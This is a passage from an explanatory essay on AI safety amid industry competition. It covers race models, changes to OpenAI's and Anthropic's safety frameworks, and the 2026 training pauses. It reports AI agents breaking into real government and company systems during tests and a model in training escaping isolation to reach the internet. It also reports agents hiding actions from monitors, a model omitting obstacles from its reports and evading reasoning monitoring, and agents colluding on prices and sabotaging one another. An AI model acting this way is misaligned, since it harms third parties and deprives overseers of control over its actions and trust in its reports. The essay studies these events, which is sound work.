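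Kwon agreed at the hearing that Services Australia might never have found the breach on its own, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either. When an agent gets into a stranger's system, the developer may be the only one able to find out, and it has reasons to keep quiet. OpenAI had been following its own standard. It now says it will notify the people affected even before it understands what happened, and it told the New South Wales government about a later hack within 48 hours. Australia is considering making such reports compulsory, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

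The portal was one of several cases. OpenAI's agents had got into data on at least five Australian government websites, and the company has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

### Would a well-aligned model have stopped itself?

One objection is that a well-aligned model would stop in any setting if it found that a supposed exercise was real. A locksmith who had agreed to break into a mock-up flat as an exercise would likewise leave if he found a family asleep inside, whatever his instructions said. On this view, better containment of the test would only be a substitute for a better model.

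The three Claude models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually worked out that the company was real but carried on. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing its software would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then concluded again that everything was simulated. It took the year 2026 on the systems' clocks as proof that somebody had staged them. The research model concluded that its target was real and stopped without anyone telling it to.

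So the model matters as well as the setting, as the objection says. But Anthropic warns that these were separate incidents and not a controlled comparison, and one model that stopped once is very little evidence. That model also stopped only after it had broken in, which limited the harm to the company but did not prevent it.

Good intentions lead to good actions only if the model is right about its situation, and here the developer's own instructions were wrong. But training models to distrust such instructions would make their capabilities harder to measure, because evaluators need a model to try its hardest in a realistic simulation. A model that gave up whenever something looked real could appear less capable than it is.

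Anthropic calls the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* points out that harm alone doesn't prove misalignment, and that the standard for judging it has to be fixed before anyone knows the outcome. The instructions in these tests set no limits on where the models could look. Even Opus 4.7 was doing its job if we judge it by the letter of those instructions, but not if we judge it by any sensible guess at what Anthropic wanted. Anthropic says that Mythos 5's conduct fell short whatever the model believed about its surroundings.

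Tests at AISI, the British institute, are better evidence of a fault in the models. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, told them which networks they could attack, and named several systems as off limits. OpenAI reports that AISI still found 19 events in which models went beyond the test, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI did not regard Sol's actions as necessary for the task. But it had never told the models how they could use the internet, and it lists this as a possible cause. Its monitoring detected the activity three days after the test began, and staff contained it within about an hour.

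The objection is most convincing in the Medicare case. Nobody had asked that agent to attack anything, and OpenAI told ITPro that its models "took actions we did not intend". An agent that did what OpenAI intended would have left the portal alone, with or without extra safeguards. But better alignment would not have made OpenAI's staff write to the Australian government any sooner after they found a breach, and it would not help much with phishing if the model never sees the attachment.

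## Why might a developer skip safety measures that work?

A company can require a person to approve an AI agent's irreversible steps without any scientific breakthrough, but it may then lose customers to rivals whose agents act without waiting for approval. Researchers use the term "safety tax" for the money, time or performance that a developer gives up to make a system safe.

The size of the safety tax depends on the product. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, treat it as high when better performance makes a system much harder to keep safe. It can be low or even negative when buyers insist on safety. Few people would buy a fast but unsafe self-driving car, so its maker needs both speed and safety to sell it.

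Krueger dislikes the related term "alignment tax" because it suggests that a developer can pay a known sum for an aligned system. Some of the work is finding out whether the system is safe, and a developer can do a great deal of it and still not know. Lost usefulness may also explain only part of what developers do. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes it as an important predictor of whether a measure is politically feasible, but perhaps not most of the explanation.

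### Who pays and who benefits

Existential safety is a common good, so even rivals that paid nothing towards it share the benefit. Suppose a company worth $500 billion could spend $1 billion to lower the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. If its directors count only the value of the company, the measure saves them $500 million on average, which is half its cost. For everyone else the measure would be well worth taking, because lowering the risk to eight billion people by that much saves eight million lives on average.

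Small risks add up across developers just as they do across releases. If ten developers each run an independent 1% risk of catastrophe every year, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.6% a year (1 − 0.99^10) and 63% over a decade. A developer that halves its own risk, perhaps at great expense, lowers the combined yearly risk only from 9.6% to 9.1%.

This calculation depends on the risks being independent. If all ten developers used the same training method and would fail in the same circumstances, the total risk could be as low as 1%. Jensen and colleagues multiply independent risks in their main model, but they also consider a case where only the winner of a race can cause a disaster.

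### A race to build the first powerful AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses that second assumption in an early model that later papers still build on. Several teams compete to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. Precautions therefore slow a team down, and going from full safety to none raises its score as much as one extra point of capability would. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

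A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win instead, it expects s(1 − e). It will leave the leader alone only if

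s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e is more than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader can still win with a safety level of at most 0.2, which leaves an 80% risk of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the maximum is 0.4 and the risk is 60%. If enmity is 0.2, the leader can take every precaution and still win, so there is no risk. The leader knows how to build a perfectly safe AI in all three cases, but in the first two it would lose the race by doing so.

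### More rivals, and more knowledge about them

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between zero and some maximum. They compared teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. For a maximum of 2 and an enmity of 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

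| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually increase the risk. When every team's capability is public, the second team tends to be closer to the leader in a larger field. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each team in a larger field is less likely to win, so it has less to lose from making its own AI riskier. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters far more to winning than cutting corners does. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

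In newer models, too, more rivals mean more danger. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and the industry shifts resources towards speed as the number of firms grows. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In Gan's model, the risk of catastrophe during that period is 53% with two racing companies, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan set the model up to reproduce the 75% figure, which comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

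The finding that information makes a race more dangerous is less certain. Armstrong and colleagues find that a race is always safest when capabilities are unknown, because a team that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, find that revealing capabilities has opposing effects, one of which is that states compete less when they discover they are far apart. Jensen and colleagues report that in a 2022 version of that work, openness lowered the risk except when rivalry was intense and a competitor could almost certainly win by cutting corners.

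### Would better alignment methods help?

If alignment research made safety measures less of a burden, developers might stop minding them, but they might also use the improvement to develop AI faster. Economists call this risk compensation, as when a driver wears a seatbelt and then drives less carefully.

*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) presents an interactive model of how this could happen with AI. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* introduces the model with a scenario in which researchers discover how to align many AI systems with little loss of performance, and they tell every company and government. A few years later, the systems that companies deploy are just as risky as before. Each company could have kept the same performance and been safer, but it accepted more risk to outdo its rivals.

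A small change to the model of Armstrong and colleagues shows how the whole benefit of a safety discovery can disappear. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chose a safety level of 0.4. If a discovery added 0.1 to every team's chance of avoiding disaster without slowing any team down, and the leader kept its old precautions, its AI would be safe with probability 0.5. But the second team could then win with an AI that was safe with probability 0.3, which is better for it than the expected payoff of 0.25 from letting the leader win. To stay ahead, the leader would have to drop precautions until its total safety was back at 0.4, leaving the risk of disaster at 60%, as it was before the discovery.

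A bigger discovery would help, because a team can't take fewer than zero precautions. If the discovery added 0.3, the leader could reach a total of 0.5, and the second team could match it only by abandoning every precaution. The risk would fall to 50%. Modeling Cooperation describes a similar pattern, in which small improvements achieve nothing until companies reach a level of performance that they can hardly raise further. Safety research may therefore help most when companies are careless, because they are already going as fast as they can and can't trade the extra safety for speed.

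In the adapted model, reducing the capability lost to each precaution lowers risk more than adding safety that takes away no capability. If each unit of safety took away half as much capability, the leader could choose a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.4 with the same total loss, and the risk would fall from 60% to 20%. The second team would gain less speed by skipping precautions, so the leader would have less to fear from it. Armstrong and colleagues similarly suggest steering research towards kinds of AI for which taking risks brings little advantage.

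In other models, developers offset less of the safety gain by racing faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if the companies didn't speed up. But they raise the share of their computing power that they devote to capability research from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. Across several such improvements, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that faster safety progress makes two firms more likely to hold back, but both may still race even if safety advances almost as fast as their top speed.

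In a race, then, better alignment methods might achieve nothing, deliver most of the hoped-for benefit, or also lead developers to show more restraint. None of these models is based on observations of what AI companies do when safety gets cheaper. Modeling Cooperation notes that in other fields risk compensation usually reduces the benefit of a safety technology without eliminating it, but expects competition to make this effect worse for AI.

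Some safety research also speeds up the race directly. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) gives the example of making models more truthful, which can also make them more capable in general. It recommends that researchers report both effects, so that others can judge whether total risk has gone down.

### Wouldn't a disaster ruin the racer too?

Self-interest may not stop a company from risking human extinction, even though the company couldn't profit from its market share afterwards. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, the payoffs in the model of Armstrong and colleagues imply that a disaster affects all the firms equally. The leader still accepts a 60% risk of disaster when its lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5.

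The objection works better against the assumption about enmity. Anyone who expects a disaster to kill her children should much prefer a rival's safe victory to a disaster. If enmity is only 0.05, a lead of 0.05 is enough for full safety. A race between people like this would be very dangerous only if they misjudged the risk. That is easy to imagine, but the model excludes it by assuming that every team knows exactly how safe its AI is.

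A shared catastrophe also deters a company less if it expects its rivals to go ahead. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that with enough competitors, firms race even though the expected value of succeeding is negative for them. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race however large the catastrophe is. If a rival is about to deploy something equally dangerous, holding back doesn't spare a company the disaster, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect its decision.

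This reasoning assumes that the rival won't stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can respond to each other. When the risk is high compared with the profit from going further, each firm prefers to stop if and only if the other stops too. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, and each knows that the other is rational, neither will go beyond a certain limit. If news of a stop travels slowly, both may race until disaster is certain. The same happens if each thinks the other is probably a fanatic who will never stop.

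Information is therefore more useful here than in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where teams choose once and can't react to what they learn. It doesn't always help, because a firm that can quickly confirm that a rival has stopped may be tempted to wait for the rival to stop first. But in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest capabilities for a while, as AI companies do with unreleased models.

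Two company leaders have described their position in similar terms. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. These remarks don't commit either company to anything, so they are only weak evidence of what the companies would do.

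Some authors think self-interest favours restraint between countries too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead states towards a moratorium on superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is a doubtful policy even for a government that cares only about its own nation.

### Don't customers and courts reward safety?

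Developers have commercial reasons to do some safety work. A developer that did none would have little to sell, because businesses don't want an agent that deletes their records. A company whose agent breaks into a stranger's computer may also have to pay for the damage.

Customers pay for safety that they can notice and that protects them. Krueger describes a "ditch of danger" between useless systems and trustworthy ones. A badly aligned system doesn't do what people ask, so nobody wants to deploy it. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful and the incentive to deploy it becomes huge, even though it still makes mistakes and nobody understands how it works. Customer demand can therefore lead a developer to make a system useful enough to deploy, but it gives the developer much less reason to go on and make the system trustworthy.

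Liability has a similar limit. A company can't pay out more than it owns, and nobody could sue after human extinction, so the threat of a lawsuit works best for accidents that people survive. Liability can still reduce existential risk when the same precaution prevents both kinds of harm. Better isolation of test machines, for example, protects other companies' databases and would also make it harder for a dangerous system to escape.

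### Is it really a race?

*Against racing to AGI* counts an actor as racing only if its main aim is to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) before others do. A company that works fast because customers want better products isn't racing in this sense. Competition between developers may also lack the finish line and single winner that the word "race" suggests. The leading model has changed many times since 2023, and the companies that lost the lead have stayed in business.

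The risk depends heavily on how much a company gains by being first. In Gan's model, a company with a year's lead over two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning the main commercial prize, compared with a third if all three are level. That advantage is enough to produce the 75% risk. If being early matters half as much, the risk falls to 49%, and if it doesn't matter at all, the risk is 12%. If the companies all move at the same speed, chosen to maximise their joint profits, the risk is 6%.

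Gan's model assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research. Gan then worked out how strong the competition must be to explain that, but did not measure how much being first is worth. If AI companies are moving that fast, and delay would reduce the risk as much as Gan assumes, then impatience and disregard for others' losses aren't enough to explain their speed. The model can't show that AI companies are in such a race.

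*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* disputes a popular comparison between AI competition and that game. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so a promise to stop is worthless unless somebody enforces it. In the high-risk case in *Racing to Ruin*, however, a firm that is sure its rival will stop wants to stop as well, so the two firms would need good information and trust more than punishment. Which description fits depends partly on how dangerous the companies believe AI to be, and they may disagree about that.

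There is also a little experimental evidence. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in a short, simplified race made more unsafe choices when they were behind. By contrast, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of competition between states, predicts that a state that is behind will not use a risky technology before it has caught up if it is only moderately hostile to the leader or not very capable. The experimental finding came from an exploratory analysis that the researchers had not registered in advance, so it needs repeating. The participants' unsafe choices also put only themselves at risk, so the experiment does not show whether they would have taken the same chances with other people's lives.

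## What has competition done to developers' safety commitments?

The race models assume a strength of competition that nobody has measured. Some evidence of how developers respond to competition comes from their safety frameworks, the published documents in which they set out what safeguards they will have before their models reach certain levels of danger. If the race argument is right, these promises should weaken as rivals catch up, and companies should rarely accept a costly delay alone. Anthropic has weakened its main promise, and OpenAI has reserved the right to weaken its own. But in 2026 OpenAI twice stopped parts of its training and cancelled a release, which fits the second prediction less well.

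### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two danger levels for capabilities such as hacking. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability could create new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards while developing it.

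OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that "we may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly. It must also judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when the framework came out.

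Two companies that both followed the clause couldn't keep lowering their precautions in response to each other, because only the more careful one could relax, and it would have to remain the more careful one. But a third company that took few precautions could lead both to lower theirs towards its level. The condition about overall risk might not prevent this, because once one dangerous model is on sale, each further one may seem to add little risk, even if together they add a lot.

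OpenAI has to announce any use of the clause, so outsiders should be able to tell if it lowers its standards this way. By itself, the clause shows only that OpenAI expected competition to put pressure on those standards.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy was stricter. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, it required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures. Anthropic made this commitment regardless of whether other developers did the same.

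Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) ended that commitment on 24 February. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its own plans include maintaining its existing protections against people who want help making chemical or biological weapons. The industry recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally.

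Anthropic's main reason is the race argument, which holds that total risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. It therefore changed its policy in response to competition it expected.

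The argument depends on Anthropic being more careful than the companies that would overtake it. That may be true, but any developer that believes this about itself can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will stop.

Some promises to delay remain. They apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines by their effect on AI research. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI research by AI has probably doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic promises to delay such a model in two situations:

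- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument. It will then delay for as long as it needs to match or exceed their safety.

These promises fit the race models well. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a larger lead can take more safety precautions without falling behind, and in *Racing to Ruin* two firms may both stop if each can see that the other has. But Anthropic makes no promise to delay when it is level with a careless or secretive rival, which is the most dangerous situation in those models. It also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

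In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, and the July version adds that it would "strongly consider" a pause in cases the promises don't cover. In those cases, however, outsiders can no longer hold the company to a pause.

### Was competition the real reason?

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research institute, reports a second justification. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a danger threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. This gave Anthropic a reason not to declare it, which might have misled the public about the risk.

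The timing fits this explanation. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the policy, perhaps just before keeping the old promise would have put it at a disadvantage for the first time.

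But the burden of a pause is hard to separate from competition. Pausing hurts a company partly because its rivals use the time to get ahead, so a company without rivals would have found the old promise much easier to keep.

People also disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. Holden Karnofsky, who had pushed for the change inside the company, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. He accepted that the company was responsible for the widespread impression that it had committed itself to pausing. A critic commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the change from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive" and argued that the old text clearly read as unconditional. Both can be right. If the escape clause was always there, the race argument also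 applies to the original promise, because Anthropic made it with competition in mind.

The new version also added requirements for Anthropic to publish regular reports on the overall risk of its models and to grade its own progress towards published safety goals. Anthropic aims to have independent outsiders review the risk reports. These requirements help outsiders judge the company's decisions, but they don't stop it from going ahead.

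A company can also change what its policy requires without a clause about rivals, and anyone who looks only for broken promises will miss such changes. In May 2026, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for models that help people develop new chemical or biological weapons. Under the February version, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help a moderately resourced team of experts. Under the new one, the model has to stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. But the new threshold also covers weapons about as bad as COVID-19, while the February version covered only far worse ones. Anthropic said it wanted to track the threat more closely, and nothing suggests that competition was behind the change.

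### What the companies stopped in 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic held back work they could have continued. OpenAI described its summer restrictions in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra is its most advanced line of models. Much of the work OpenAI stopped was reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for good results.

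| When | What stopped | For how long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | OpenAI restored them in stages | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face |
| July to August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks | To secure its research systems and extend monitoring |
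| August | OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | To test safeguards and gather evidence of alignment |
| September | OpenAI's training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model had got onto the internet |
| Late September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled | The model didn't stay within its authorisation well enough |
| By November | One stage of Anthropic's training, and some of its tests with internet access | Temporary | To strengthen security |

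These measures delayed research and used computing power. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it watched. The two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, about half the median time for which a model has led Epoch AI's index since 2023. That is long enough to matter in a close race, though both companies continued other work and kept developing new models.

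The August pause didn't solve the problem. On 20 September, just over three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, a model in training exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from isolated environments and reached the live internet. Some of these flaws were probably already there when the large run restarted. OpenAI fixed them and resumed training on 1 October, this time without internet access.

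Two outside groups, Redwood Research and the AI evaluator METR, had also reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told both groups it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Nobody can find every flaw, and even an extra month might not have been enough. Still, OpenAI decided for itself when its systems were safe enough to resume training, and its judgment in August was too optimistic.

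### Why did OpenAI hold back?

OpenAI's own framework partly explains the slowdown. On 7 August, the company said it couldn't rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability, so the model needed safeguards during development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown. A ​promise made before anyone knew what OpenAI would have to give up to keep it therefore seems to have had some effect. OpenAI also chose to apply the rule while it was still unsure of Astra's abilities, when it could have put off the decision by asking for more tests.

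The incidents explain the scope of the pauses well. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI first restricted the runs that could execute code or reach the internet. After the September escape, it stopped training, tested the isolation and cut off internet access. But the incidents can't explain everything, since OpenAI says Astra had no part in the Hugging Face break-in and told Axios that the wider changes were not solely a response to it, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

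OpenAI may also have wanted to keep its staff. Several people in senior safety and ethics roles had recently left, including the head of safety systems. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman of the AI safety non-profit Fathom argued that more researchers would have left if there had been no pause. If he is right, competition sometimes favours safety, because companies compete for researchers. He also called OpenAI's effort legitimate, and a company can want both to be safe and to keep its staff.

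Legal exposure is another plausible motive. OpenAI has a separate document on how it meets Californian and European legal requirements, and says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. This suggests regulators didn't directly require all of its safeguards, but it doesn't show whether the company's lawyers were worried about lawsuits.

Finally, OpenAI's leaders may have come to see the risk as greater. Altman said the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement-learning run before continuing it. People who privately thought the danger was small would have little reason to propose such a burdensome requirement, unless they expected it to hamper their rivals more.

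The cancelled release is weaker evidence of restraint than it first appears. OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. An agent with these faults could be dangerous, but it would also be a poor product, so holding it back could have been good for both safety and sales. The race argument does not imply that companies neglect safety that customers will pay for.

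### Anthropic's case against a pause

In August Anthropic, long the more publicly cautious of the two, published a 186-page report and said that a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if it followed the safeguards described there. It argued that these safeguards prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause. Its models had also broken into real systems, but unlike OpenAI's, they hadn't escaped from isolation to do so.

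Anthropic continued while the other company paused, as the race models predict, and Axios pointed out that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. But Anthropic's reasons could also be correct. If its safeguards were better, a pause would have improved safety less. Its report is poor evidence either way, because a company continuing for commercial reasons would have published much the same thing.

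Anthropic later held some work back too. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), which relays an Axios investigation from 24 November, reports that Anthropic had delayed part of its pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from large amounts of data. It had also temporarily suspended some tests that gave models internet access. Both companies accepted that some work should wait, so the dispute in August was over whether the danger justified a broader stop.

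### A new release and talk of a limit

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after cancelling GPT-6.1. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the release came days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, and OpenAI advertised a higher score than Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a test of professional work. The timing is weak evidence of competition, because two companies that release models every few weeks will often do so close to each other's big events.

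GPT-6.2's safety results were mixed. According to OpenAI's own report, as described in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitoring of its reasoning. Poor communication with users was one of the reasons OpenAI gave for cancelling GPT-6.1. The published results compare GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, not GPT-6.1, so it could still be a clear improvement on the cancelled model. Alternatively, OpenAI may have released GPT-6.2 in November with some of the problems that led it to cancel GPT-6.1 in September.

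Some employees of both companies told Axios that unreleased models had become harder to control and that some might never reach the public. The companies were debating whether to keep future models inside their laboratories or to stop training more advanced ones. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a limit on the most powerful systems until people have reliable ways to control them. Neither company had committed to a general halt.

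### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The most useful evidence would be conditions for ending a pause that were written down before it began. Concern about risk would be a good explanation if OpenAI resumed once it had met those conditions, but competition would be a better one if it relaxed them as a rival's launch approached. The companies' internal records could settle the question, but outsiders would need access to them.

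The order of events also helps show why OpenAI stopped training. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* dates the September escape to the 20th, 11 days before training resumed, so OpenAI must have stopped almost immediately. Public criticism of the escape can't have caused so fast a response, though OpenAI may have expected some. Comparing dates could also test whether staff departures or legal threats influenced companies' decisions, if the companies published when they made each one.

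A harder test would be a model that works well, has caused no embarrassing incident and would sell, but that its developer believes carries a small risk of catastrophe. If the developer withheld it while a rival sold something equally capable, reputation, liability and product quality would explain little of that decision, and the race argument would have failed in an important case. For the test to count, the developer would also have to stop using the model internally. A company that keeps its best model for its own researchers gives up sales but may develop the next one faster, and Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system inside the company doesn't eliminate the risk.

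## Can individually aligned AI systems cause harm together?

Even if every developer withheld its models until they did what their principals intended, those models could still cause harm together, and a simple game shows how.

Two insurance companies use AI to settle claims, and each has a person check the large payouts. Each company asks its own AI system whether to keep this human review. If both keep it, each company earns 3. If only one drops it, that company settles claims faster, takes its rival's customers and earns 4, while the rival earns 0. If both drop it, neither gains customers, both pay for mistakes that nobody catches, and each earns 1.

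An AI system that faithfully serves the first company will recommend dropping review. If the rival keeps review, dropping it earns the company 4 instead of 3, and if the rival drops it, dropping it earns 1 instead of 0. The same reasoning applies to the rival's AI system, so both companies drop review and earn 1 each, when they would have earned 3 each by keeping it. Neither system misunderstood its instructions, deceived anyone or made a mistake.

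The game is a prisoner's dilemma, and two honest human consultants would give the same advice. The game disproves only the inference that if every AI system serves its own principal well, the principals will do well together. Its payoffs are fictional, so it doesn't show how often real companies are in this position.

The insurers may do better if they face the same choice every year. Suppose each keeps review until the other drops it, and then drops it for good. If the chance of another year is always p, keeping review earns an expected total of 3/(1 − p), while dropping it now earns 4 + p/(1 − p). Keeping review earns at least as much if p is at least 1/3, and faithful AI systems could then both recommend it. But an insurer can't easily check whether its rival still does internal review. And if both have already dropped it, neither gains by being the only one to bring it back.

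Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) mentions a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which AI agents could talk to one another. The agents all settled on the same strategy and stopped cooperating at the same moment, which badly reduced their rewards. Anthropic gives no figures for this game.

### Agents that serve different users

In one of these experiments, three to eight agents, each aiming to maximise its own profit, competed to sell goods that they all bought at the same wholesale price. In the textbook version of this market, sellers undercut one another until the price is close to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched prices to the penny by reading a public list. Competing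 sellers with equal costs also end up charging the same price, so matching prices suggest collusion only if they stay well above cost. Anthropic judged that the agents were still colluding.

The insurers lost money because their AI systems didn't cooperate, but here the agents did cooperate, and their customers would have paid higher prices as a result. Making AI systems better at cooperating can therefore harm other people. Whether the agents were misaligned depends on what the sellers wanted. A law-abiding seller would object, because price fixing is illegal in many countries, but a seller who cared only about profit would not.

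Agents can also ruin a shared resource without any agreement among them. Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so they set up programs that requested a turn 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,500.

Such pile-ups happen partly because copies of the same model tend to make the same choices. When 30 agents began building a game together, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. This was harmless, but the same uniformity could be dangerous in a bank or a power grid. If 1,000 independent agents each have a 1% chance of making a disastrous bet, about ten will make it. If all 1,000 always decide alike, there is a 99% chance that none will and a 1% chance that all will. The average number of bad bets is the same, but the second system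 can collapse all at once. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than in its experiments, because they will have different information and won't all be Claude models.

In one experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of a model incompatible instructions. Each had to rewrite the same piece of software in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours for each model. With every model, the copies quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended either with one copy locking the others out or with no resolution. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce.

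The 98% is encouraging, but it describes only how the episodes ended. Models in the Mythos class often locked the other agents out before reaching a truce. Anthropic warns that a more capable model can take forceful action faster, so an early lockout might do lasting damage before any truce.

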